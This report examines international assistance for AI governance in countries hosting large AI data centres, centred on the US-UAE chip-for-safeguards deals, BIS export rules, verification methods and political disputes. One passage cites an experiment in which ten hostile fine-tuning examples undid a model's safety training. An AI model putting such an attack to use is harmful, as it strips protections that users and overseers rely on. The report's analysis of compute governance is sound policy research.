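# International assistance for AI governance in countries that host large-scale computing: bilateral agreements and multilateral funding

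## How outside help reaches countries that host AI computing

International assistance for AI governance is help that a government receives from another state or an international organisation to make and enforce rules for artificial intelligence. It can take the form of technical assistance, which covers money, training, equipment and seconded experts, or access to restricted technology. This help matters most for host countries, which have large AI data centres on their territory, regardless of who owns or uses them. The data centres hold compute, the processing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models.

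Countries that host AI computing receive outside help through bilateral agreements and multilateral bodies. In a bilateral agreement, two governments settle the terms directly, as the United States and the United Arab Emirates did when they exchanged advanced chips for safeguards. An intergovernmental body, or a fund that many states run together, decides on and delivers multilateral help, as the proposed United Nations fund for AI capacity would.

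Recipients usually promise something in return, and the promise can fail in several ways. The commitment may be weak, since a press statement is easier to break than a treaty. There may be nobody except the recipient checking whether it keeps its word. Or the recipient may never carry out the promise. A ministry can announce an inspection regime, and a parliament can pass the law for it, without anyone ever visiting a data centre.

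### Why location gives a government power

Compute is easier to regulate than software, data and know-how, which cross borders easily. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons: large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them; a state can restrict who obtains advanced chips; and regulators can count the operations that chips perform, which gives a rough measure of what a developer can build.

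International law lets a state regulate conduct on its own territory. A country that hosts a data centre can therefore license the building, demand its records, send inspectors or, as a last resort, cut the power. According to Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, governments have begun to treat compute as a geostrategic resource partly because of the prospect of such control.

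The host seldom holds this power alone, because the home government of the company running a data centre may also regulate that company abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with reported AI uses. These estimates are rough because they use investment as a proxy for computing capacity, and the public record named no operator for about half the projects. Ownership of the chips is even more concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An American company running a data centre abroad is subject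 to two governments, and may well take the US government more seriously than the host's.

Legal authority is also of little use to a ministry if nobody there can read a cluster's usage logs. To use its position, a host needs governance capacity, meaning the staff, legal powers, knowledge and tools to make and enforce rules for AI. Even governments with years of practice rely on what companies tell them. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the United States had a reporting rule until January 2025, and Britain tests models by agreement with their developers. Ansari found that none of the three had the technical means to independently check the compute figures that companies report. A country that acquired its first large AI campus last year has less experience and few places to learn. Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in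 the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the main international collaborations on AI governance.

### Where the compute stands

All figures on the location of compute are estimates, and the best-known ones are old. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about three-quarters of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters* estimates that the data behind those shares covered only 10–20% of world capacity as of March 2025, and Epoch AI has since retired the dataset. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses the same data to put the American share at about 75%, so it does not independently confirm the earlier figure. It puts the European Union's share below 5%. China's share varies greatly with the unit of measurement. *Compute Forecast*,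 by the scenario project Europe 2031, counts compute by owner rather than location and puts China at about 11% of the world total in electrical power but only 5% in chip performance, because Chinese chips do less work per watt.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents, in data centres with 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity. An H100-equivalent is a unit based on one widely used Nvidia chip. Site-by-site data have improved. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* database, which analysts build from satellite images, permits and company statements, covered 99 sites in late November 2026. The 86 sites it covered in September made up an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* overview. Most of the large sites are in the United States.

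Among the hosts outside the United States and China, Malaysia already has a very large site in operation. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* entry describes a campus in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, with about 584,000 H100-equivalents and 473 megawatts of power for computing equipment. That is roughly 40% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI's analysts do not know who owns the chips. At the end of 2024, only two of the ten buildings in that count were running, with about 34,000 H100-equivalents, so Malaysian officials had 21 months to prepare for a seventeenfold increase.

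The United Arab Emirates has the most prominent plan. As of 18 November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* entry listed the Abu Dhabi site as under construction, with no compute yet running. It projected 200 megawatts for December 2026 and one gigawatt for January 2028. The latest satellite image in the entry was a year old, so its account of progress is largely inferred.

Elsewhere, far more capacity has been announced than built. Europe 2031 puts the total of gigawatt-scale announcements at 5 GW each in the Emirates and India, 4 GW in South Korea, 3.6 GW in Canada, 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 GW in Brazil, and projects that Europe will reach about 2 GW by the end of 2026. Not all of the announced capacity will be built. South Korea, for example, had no major publicly known AI cluster in operation when Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June 2026.

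Most countries have no data centres for advanced AI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites an Oxford analysis that found them in only 32 countries. Among host countries, Lehdonvirta and colleagues distinguish a "Compute North", with chips fit for training models, from a "Compute South", whose chips serve mainly to run trained models. Governments in the Compute South therefore have little to enforce under a rule about training runs.

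### What the help is for

Outside help can aim at three different things, and negotiators often speak of all of them as safety.

Chip-security safeguards keep chips, and remote access to them, from reaching forbidden users. They mainly target diversion, the transfer of controlled goods to a user or place that the export permission does not allow. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months, using false shipping papers to hide their destination, before American prosecutors broke it up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of advanced chips, is the agency most concerned with such cases.

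Model-safety measures guard against harm from the AI systems themselves. They include testing a model before release, reporting incidents and limiting what customers may do with it. Governance capacity is broader, since it covers the officials and laws a state would need for any AI rule, including rules no foreign provider has asked for.

Success with one of these need not produce the others. Gomes sorts the main threats by the layer at which someone could counter them. The listed remedies for evasion of export rules are location checks on the chip, customs enforcement and penalties for suppliers, with no software measures. The remedies for removal of a model's safety training include fresh safety tests after each modification, mandatory attack exercises and liability for whoever deploys the altered model. In one experiment that Gomes cites, ten hostile training examples costing under twenty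 cents were enough to compromise a model's safety training. A data centre could account for every chip, admit only approved customers, and still run a model whose safety training has been compromised.

A ministry whose staff have taken excellent courses on AI ethics may still have no power to enter a server hall. An agreement that pays for guards and customs software improves the host country's security and customs processing, but it helps the country's AI regulator only if another clause provides for that.

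### How the two channels work

Some arrangements fall between a bilateral deal and a pooled fund, in which donors give up individual control over where their money goes. With earmarked funding, a donor pays an international body but specifies the country or purpose. A small group of states may also make rules for its own members. The table shows typical arrangements, but actual agreements vary.

| | Bilateral channel | Earmarked funding | Small group of states | Pooled fund |
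|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The provider government, or the host's own buyers if the benefit is permission to import | One donor, through an international body | Each member, for its own part | Many donors, into one account |
| Who chooses the recipient | The provider | The donor | The existing members | A governing board, under eligibility rules |
| Who writes the conditions | The two governments, case by case | The donor, within the body's rules | The members, for one another | The board, for all recipients alike |
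| Who checks | The provider's officials, or its companies | The body's staff, who report to the donor | Members' officials or a small joint office | The body's staff, outside evaluators or inspectors |
| What the payers can withdraw | Licences, money, staff, later deliveries | The next contribution | Shared access, or membership | The next instalment, after a board decision |

In bilateral AI assistance, the most valuable thing on offer is usually permission to buy chips. The host, or companies building there, can buy them with their own money, so the provider need not spend anything. This gives a state that controls chip exports far more bargaining power than its aid budget would suggest. Very few states can play this role, because a government with money but no chip industry can offer little beyond courses and equipment.

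Multilateral funding depends on general rules. Natorski uses the political scientist John Ruggie's classic definition of multilateralism as coordination among three or more states through principles that specify proper conduct for a class of actions. In a fund, the same conditions therefore apply to every recipient in a category. A host can accept an inspection more easily if its neighbours undergo the same one, and no single donor can rewrite the terms after a quarrel. But multilateral funds are slower and less suited to particular cases. Conditions that suit thirty countries will rarely address a Washington export official's worry about one campus in Johor, and a board that includes recipients may hesitate to cut anyone off.

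Compliance is hard to check under both bilateral and multilateral assistance, for different reasons. A government that monitors its own bilateral agreement can use its intelligence services and company records, but it may have reason to overlook a breach if its firms earn money in the host country or it needs the host's help on other matters. An international secretariat has less at stake commercially but also less information, because it usually needs the host's consent to enter and works from documents the host supplies.

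Earmarked funding lets the donor bypass the board. The donor picks the country, and the international body supplies the staff, the accounting rules and a more neutral name. Small groups go part of the way in the other direction, because members bind one another by common rules but decide who can join. The coalition of democracies that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose is one such group. It could include joint research on safety and security, and common standards for transparency and incident reporting. By design, it would exclude hosts that are not democracies, some of which have the largest building plans.

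### When a host keeps its promise

A short inequality describes when a host will keep a promise that it could profit from breaking:

*d* × *w* × *B* > *G*

Here *d* is the chance that somebody detects the breach, *w* is the chance that the provider then withdraws the benefit, *B* is the value to the host of what the provider can still withdraw, and *G* is the gain from breaking the promise. The left-hand side is the host's expected loss from cheating.

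The numbers in this example are invented. A host has promised to keep a foreign company out of its data centres, and in return the provider will license five yearly batches of chips, each worth $2 billion to the host. Secretly renting capacity to the banned company would bring in $1.2 billion. The chance of detection is 50%, and the chance that the provider then stops the remaining deliveries is 40%, so the host's expected loss from cheating is 20% of the value of the deliveries still to come.

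| Batches already delivered | Value still to come (*B*) | Expected loss from cheating | Against a gain of $1.2bn, the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10bn | $2.0bn | keeps the promise |
| 1 | $8bn | $1.6bn | keeps the promise |
| 2 | $6bn | $1.2bn | is indifferent |
| 3 | $4bn | $0.8bn | breaks it |
| 4 | $2bn | $0.4bn | breaks it |
| 5 | $0 | $0 | breaks it |

Between the top row and the bottom one, the chips have arrived and the provider cannot easily take them back, while the host's character and the text of the agreement stay the same. Better inspection helps for a while. After three batches, raising the chance of detection from 50% to 80% increases the expected loss to $1.28 billion, which is just enough. After four batches, even certain detection is not enough, because a 40% chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of only $0.8 billion. After five, more inspection makes no difference.

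A provider that understands this will try to keep *B* from shrinking. Yearly quotas do this as long as the host wants next year's chips. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements suggest that the Emirati company G42, the American company Oracle, or both, could buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Spare parts, software support and newer generations of chips have a similar effect. Even a delay can be expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, or about 5.5% of its value. Although the estimate is for an American site, it gives an idea of what a suspended licence could cost, even without a cancellation.

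The operator's nationality also matters. If a company from the provider country runs the data centre, the provider keeps some control over the chips after delivery because it can give the company orders. But the company loses revenue if the provider pulls out, and will presumably tell its home government so, which lowers *w*. I would not assume these effects cancel out.

The inequality covers only a host's willingness to keep its promises. A host may also break a promise because it has too few customs officers to notice a missing crate. Threats do little in that case, but training and equipment might help. A fund that pays for courses has much less to withdraw than a government that licenses chips, so its recipients probably comply mainly where they wanted the result anyway. The inequality also treats the host as a single decision-maker, although a ministry, a state investment company and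 a data-centre operator may each want something different.

### What an inspector can check

The chance of detection depends on access and technology. Satellite images can already reveal a large campus, but its tenants are easier to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts combine commercial satellite images with permits and company disclosures to estimate a site's power and compute. Analysts could estimate the Johor campus's power at 473 megawatts this way, but could not identify the chips' owner or the customers. Trade statistics offer another indirect check. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. Such totals can reveal a problem but not where the chips are held.

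With the operator's cooperation an inspector can learn much more. Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms by readiness and counts several as usable today:

- Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. They stop at the edge of each company's own systems, and do not cover a firm that runs its own machines.
- Power meters reveal sustained heavy use. They cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.
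- Software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

Identity checks on customers, like those banks perform, are close to ready, but if one provider turns a customer away, the customer can split the job among several others.

The chip itself would be the best source of evidence about its use, but the technology for this is the least mature. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that record its operations, but they were built for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. One proposed design would place small security blocks across the chip, each with a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works and must be renewed. With such a chip, the provider in the example above would still have renewals to withhold after delivery. No working prototype existed at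 the time of the review. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough.

Export rules depend on a seller being able to tell who uses a chip after the sale and whether it has moved to a third country, but Ansari notes that the controls provide no means of finding out. Ansari proposes hardware that shows signs of tampering, comparable to what nuclear inspectors rely on, which is a less strict standard than hardware that nobody can tamper with. Such hardware would settle only questions about chips and their use. A power meter cannot show whether an operator tested a model for dangerous abilities or reported an incident. To find out, a host country needs people who can examine the model and a law that requires the operator to let them in.

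## The United Arab Emirates: chips in return for safeguards

The United Arab Emirates has wider access to American AI chips than any other Gulf state, and its officials have offered safeguards against diversion in return. Most of the negotiations and deals have involved G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that the state effectively controls. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. American officials distrusted G42 because of its ties to Huawei and other Chinese firms, so the early safeguards dealt mainly with China.

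### The Microsoft assurances of 2024

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat, and G42 agreed to move key parts of its computing to Microsoft's Azure cloud. The companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between the two companies (Chavez, 2025, *U.S. AI Statecraft*), although both governments had a say in the negotiations.

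The two companies promised to obey American export law, raise their security standards and prevent diversion of Microsoft's technology. A joint Microsoft-G42 committee is to review compliance every quarter. A breach can bring financial penalties, and Microsoft can take a dispute to arbitration in London instead of an Emirati court. Neither company has released the agreement's text, so these details come from Microsoft's statements and press reports. According to Microsoft, G42 must check its customers' identities to exclude Chinese entities. Microsoft also considered a "vault within a vault", which would isolate the chips and the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from the rest of the building.

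G42 went beyond the contract's requirements by removing Huawei equipment, selling its stakes in Chinese technology companies and promising to screen business partners against the US government's list of restricted parties. In September 2024 the US government approved exports of advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the Emirates, with limits on who could use the chips and how.

The contract has clearer penalties than any later arrangement in the Emirates, but it appears to cover only the machines that Microsoft runs inside G42's buildings. It does not seem to cover G42's projects that use other companies' technology. Microsoft operates the cloud, so it is well placed to detect a breach. It is less certain to act on one, because it would be seeking penalties from a company in which it owns shares.

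### The 2025 framework and the first licences

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and a plan for a 5-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centres. Only the big American cloud companies and other approved providers could use the computing power, and the two governments would cooperate on identity checks for customers. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

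The governments published very little of what they had agreed. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) has four short paragraphs and refers to "a set of joint commitments" without listing them. In it, the governments promised to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the agreement and monitor progress. That group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, more than nine months after the deadline for setting it up.

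Press reports said that under a preliminary agreement the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with 100,000 for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. Chavez expected the licences to bar Chinese technology and staff, require usage logs and audits, and give American officials a right of inspection. But as of October 2025 the negotiators had not settled the detailed security conditions, and Stargate UAE had no equivalent of the Microsoft contract. Middle East Eye reported that US officials were reluctant to sell directly to a company run by the Emirati spy chief.

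In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave G42 its first large approval, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, and allowed the Saudi company Humain the same amount. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that this is enough for one 100-megawatt data centre in each country, and about a third of what G42 had wanted each year. The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and reportedly acted only after pressing the Emirates to deliver on its investment pledges. Delivery was also slow. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed that a first batch had arrived but did not say how many chips it contained, and G42 had received nothing more by early July.

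### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS replaced case-by-case licensing with a standing permission for a short list of recipients. The Emirates had been in Country Groups D:3 and D:4 under American export law, which restrict exports because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. BIS moved the country from both to Country Group A:5, which contains Washington's closest export-control partners. Exporters can use the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception to ship many military and dual-use goods to A:5 countries without applying for a licence.

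However, the Emirates did not get the full benefits of A:5. The Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, limits them to recipients named in a new list, Supplement No. 8. BIS also kept a licence requirement for AI chips going to the Emirates that it does not enforce for other A:5 countries, but it exempted the companies and agencies on the list.

| Recipient in the Emirates | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under STA | Expiry |
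|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| All others, including other state-owned companies and government contractors | Only if BIS adds them to the list | Only if BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

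A chip sale qualifies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so G42 cannot pass chips to an unlisted Emirati company without a licence. Sales to listed companies are still subject to separate American controls on dangerous end uses and forbidden end users. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review add that the State Department still licenses goods under its own arms regulations, including many spacecraft items.

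Other companies in the Emirates can ask BIS to add them. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments have no stated role. BIS has promised to weigh each applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", but it has not explained what an applicant must submit.

The rule does not limit how many chips an approved company may buy, whereas the November licence capped purchases at 35,000. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year. Its officials could attach conditions each time a company applied, and Just Security's analysts concluded in July that some earlier conditions would lapse. They singled out the limits on Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centres, which BIS had imposed through licences that approved companies no longer needed.

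Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief in a May 2025 interview about the Gulf deals that remote access worried her more than chip smuggling. She argued that inspections and location tracking can deal fairly well with smuggled chips, but a Chinese customer who rents computing time through a shell company never touches the hardware. Only careful identity checks would find that customer, and the United States has less control over those checks when another country performs them.

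### The April 2027 deadline

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they must apply to keep their status. (The date is 10 April in Egan, Leiter and colleagues' *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), a client memo from the law firm Skadden, but 6 April in the rule itself.)

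BIS did not define "US company." EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control specialists said they had never seen such a clause. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state or put its most sensitive business under a separate American-controlled board, or it might have to sell a majority stake to American investors. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about a majority sale, and Emirati officials have reportedly promised that Americans will own most of the company. G42 has said only that it has substantial American ties and will comply with all requirements. Political economist June Park, interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring the company.

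American ownership would give Washington more control over the chips, since American law applies to American companies wherever they operate. US law enforcement could also use a warrant to obtain the companies' data from any country. That would hurt G42's business of selling "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, which want to control their own computing power. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that the change would "fatally compromise" the sales pitch.

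The deadline gives BIS a date on which it can refuse something G42 still wants, which is useful for the reasons given in the previous section, but it is a weaker tool than a yearly quota. Until April, G42 can buy as many chips as Nvidia will supply and its buildings can hold. It has a strong reason to buy early, because it keeps all of those chips even if BIS refuses to renew.

### What each side has promised

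The Emirati case rests on four documents, and only the July rule is public in full.

| Document | Parties | How binding | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance agreement, April 2024 | Microsoft and G42 | A contract with penalties and arbitration | No |
| AI Acceleration Partnership, May 2025 | The two governments | Unclear | Summaries only |
| Chip licence for G42, November 2025 | The US government and the licensed parties | Enforceable under export law | No |
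| BIS rule, July 2026 | The United States alone | Binds exporters, and BIS can amend it | Yes |

The public text is an American regulation that mentions Emirati commitments only among the reasons for BIS's decision. If the Emirates broke one of those commitments, it would lose nothing under the rule unless BIS decided to act.

BIS could remove a company from the list as quickly as it added it, because export rules are exempt from the usual period of public notice and comment. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the regulation still requires a licence worldwide for the more powerful of the two classes of AI chip, and BIS has only stated that it will not enforce this requirement against approved recipients. A new statement could largely undo the concession for those chips.

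Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies warned The Cipher Brief, however, that the United States would not get back chips already in Abu Dhabi "anytime soon". Washington would also have much to lose by withdrawing. The Emirates has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42. The United States also has military bases in the country. Chavez warned in 2025 that Gulf money could reverse the leverage that chip exports were supposed to provide. Washington therefore seems unlikely to punish anything short of a flagrant breach.

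The promises about money are more specific than those about security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) records that the Emirates reaffirmed its commitment to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. A State Department note on the March 2026 meeting, reproduced on the website UAE Preferred, repeats the figure of $1.4 trillion. In it, American officials describe their own commitments as "ironclad". These include continued Emirati access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", though the note does not explain how compliance would be demonstrated.

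No public condition concerns model safety. BIS did not require approved companies to test models, report incidents or limit how customers use the models. The Emirati foreign ministry's summary mentions efforts to "responsibly deploy AI infrastructure" but gives no details. The UAE Embassy in Washington says on its web page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* that the Microsoft contract covers "responsible AI", but outsiders cannot check this without the contract's text. The public documents also include no provision for training or staffing an Emirati AI regulator. The working group discussed export controls, investment screening and the protection of technology.

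### What outsiders can check

The best-documented check is the BIS export control officer. BIS said in the July rule that it keeps one in the Emirates and works with local authorities to stop smuggling networks from diverting American goods. Park thinks this may make Emirati compliance easier for Washington to judge than Saudi compliance. But the officer covers all sensitive American goods passing through one of the world's busiest trading hubs, not just those in data centres, and BIS gave no figure for visits to data centres. In the same week as the rule, The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported that the head of BIS considered its enforcement staff too small.

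Emirati officials describe a much fuller system. In his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) wrote that Emirati organisations buying controlled technology would work within a "Regulated Technology Environment", G42's set of physical and digital security rules. He promised "regular audits, third-party validations, and active oversight by both nations' governments". He did not name an auditor or a standard, and later official statements do not report any audit results.

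Some independent evidence supports parts of this. In the March 2026 note, the State Department called the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational" and said both governments regard it as a "gold-standard" framework. American officials have presumably seen more of it than the public has, but they were promoting the partnership. Adamson had visited a data centre in the Emirates by May 2025 and found its controls robust in many ways. She said that many such sites do not admit Chinese nationals. Her visit to one site, before the first large delivery to G42, is weak evidence about the clusters that came later.

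G42's most ambitious safeguard is a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. The embassy says it uses cryptography to track every workload and every token (the small unit of text that a model processes) on a cluster, and to confirm in real time that only authorised users have access. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, has said it could give American policymakers "total transparency". The State Department wrote in March 2026 that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the system, and the embassy calls it a pilot on a page updated after the July rule.

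A working version would help inspectors monitor remote renting, which satellite images and customs checks cannot reveal. It would record which account ran which job, so inspectors could compare those accounts with the list of approved customers. But an account can belong to a shell company. G42 is also building the system meant to monitor it, and the public descriptions do not specify who holds the cryptographic keys or whether American officials can examine the code. Helberg described the arrangement as voluntary, so G42 could apparently end it without breaking an agreement.

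Before the July rule, Hussain (2026), in *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, proposed making checks of this kind compulsory by putting location trackers in the chips, requiring the Emirates to report on the status of each shipment, and basing the size of future shipments on past compliance. BIS adopted none of these measures in the rule. Once G42 could buy without a licence, BIS could also no longer impose them through routine licensing.

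### What the Emirates has built

The main Emirati legal safeguard, an export-control system for dual-use goods, is older than the chip deals. According to Hussain, it is the only such system in the Gulf, and the Emirates modelled it largely on technology sharing in nuclear energy, where it has had an agreement with the United States since 2009. BIS calls the country a "regional leader" in enforcing such controls. The official accounts of the AI partnership mention no new Emirati law on AI chips or data centres. The March meeting ended with a plan for more technical exchanges about export controls and investment screening.

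G42 has therefore done most of the implementation itself. It removed the Huawei equipment, sold its Chinese holdings and built the Regulated Technology Environment. A company can move faster than a parliament, but it can also reverse its policies more easily, and its security staff cannot regulate other operators.

Sources disagree on whether the campus is on schedule. In May 2025 Al Otaiba said 200 megawatts were planned for 2026, while the embassy's page now gives a figure of 500 megawatts for that year. In October 2026 an executive at a state-owned AI company told El Colombiano that work had "never stopped" and that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished (*¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*). Epoch AI's analysts, who had only an old satellite image, still listed no working compute there in mid-November. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces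 its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the campus at its full 5 gigawatts could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

### The war with Iran

The 2026 war damaged data centres in the Gulf. In March, Iranian attacks hit two of Amazon's facilities in the Emirates. Amazon announced in September that it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there. Iran also attacked Amazon's data centres in Bahrain, and struck them again in July after a ceasefire collapsed. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's elite military force, released a video threatening Stargate UAE.

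*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Abu Dhabi now plans to replace the single campus with a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites. Dispersal makes military sense, but it complicates verification. A dozen protected sites would need more inspection visits than one enormous campus, which is easy to see from space and needs only one team of inspectors. Satellite images would probably also reveal less about each of the smaller sites.

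The war also weakened the commercial case for building data centres in the Emirates. Two Just Security analysts had modelled data-centre economics and found that connecting a 100-megawatt site before the war took about 22 months in the Emirates, slightly less than in the United States. They then assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending. Under those assumptions, the return on an Emirati data centre is likely to fall below that on an American one. The result depends on how long the fighting lasts, and the Emirates may accept a lower return for strategic reasons.

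The agreement survived the first months of the war, and the Emirates emerged with better terms. The working group met in March, during the fighting. In July BIS cited Emirati support in the war as a reason for the upgrade.

### Compliance or military partnership?

BIS listed defence cooperation before technology protection in its reasons for the rule. The rule's background section opens with decades of joint work against Iran and its allies. It then cites the Emirates' status as a US Major Defense Partner since September 2024 and their "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, followed by trade and investment. Technology protection comes in the next paragraph. The press release follows the same order. Its first sentence covers the defence partnership and the war, and the Emirati "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology" appears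 a paragraph later.

In the rule, BIS cited a commitment and a system of controls but no results, such as audit findings, inspection counts or the number of chips officials had accounted for. The rule does not mention the Regulated Technology Environment or the Common Operating Picture. When BIS issued the rule, G42 had held its first batch of directly licensed chips for a few months at most, too short a time to prove much. Other companies in the Emirates must show BIS their compliance record to get on the list, but BIS added G42 and Core42 itself.

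The rule also suggests a military reward. The UAE's removal from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 makes it easier for Americans to support Emirati drone and missile programmes, which are unrelated to how G42 runs its data centres. The Emirati armed forces also received full access to the STA licence exception.

Some evidence still suggests that compliance contributed to the upgrade. G42 spent two years cutting its Chinese ties, and the May 2025 framework came before the war. BIS also showed some caution by giving G42 chips but not STA, and by setting an expiry date. Saudi Arabia, which has a weaker defence status and a less visible control system, got no comparable upgrade. Park thinks both differences help to explain the gap, but comparing only two countries cannot separate their effects. The most plausible reading is that G42's safeguards made the upgrade defensible, while the military partnership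 determined its size and timing. This is a discouraging precedent for other hosts, since few can offer Washington help in a war.

### The dispute in Washington

Objections began as soon as the Gulf deals became public. In a May 2025 letter quoted by The Japan Times, a group of Senate Democrats led by Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer called the announcements a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, asked for "verifiable guardrails". The White House pointed to the Emirati pledge of "stringent measures", and its AI adviser, David Sacks, argued that security agreements and a "trust-but-verify" approach could easily deal with diversion.

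The July rule intensified the dispute. In a letter of 5 August published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren pointed out that the Emirates belongs to none of the four multilateral export-control regimes and had not tried to join any. Every other country in A:5, she wrote, is a member of at least one. She also cited the country's long history as a transit point for controlled goods bound for China and Iran. Citing three former officials and two other people, Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* had reported that the administration ignored warnings from career staff at the Commerce Department.

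BIS's published answer to the diversion argument, given in the rule, is that the Emirates has effective controls and that an American officer is there to work with its authorities. This does not address the question of membership or explain what had changed since BIS last considered the Emirates a proliferation concern. On 19 August, Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks asked what had changed, in a letter from Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office (2026). They also requested the text of any agreements between the two governments on export controls, which suggests that even senior members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had not seen them.

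Critics also allege a conflict of interest. Days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, used an investment firm to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for a reported $500 million. Four months later the administration announced the chip deal. Warren called the arrangement corrupt on the day of the July rule, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), and demanded testimony from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS.

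The White House has denied any connection, saying that the president's assets are in a trust managed by his children and "there are no conflicts of interest" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Kessler testified that he had never discussed export restrictions on the Emirates with the president's family or World Liberty Financial, but according to Kamlager-Dove he did not answer whether Lutnick had. The New York Times interviewed more than 75 people about the two deals and presented no direct evidence of an explicit link, as Common Dreams noted in its summary of the investigation. The allegation of a link therefore rests on the timing of the deals and on who benefited. The complaint about missing evidence of compliance does not depend on that allegation.

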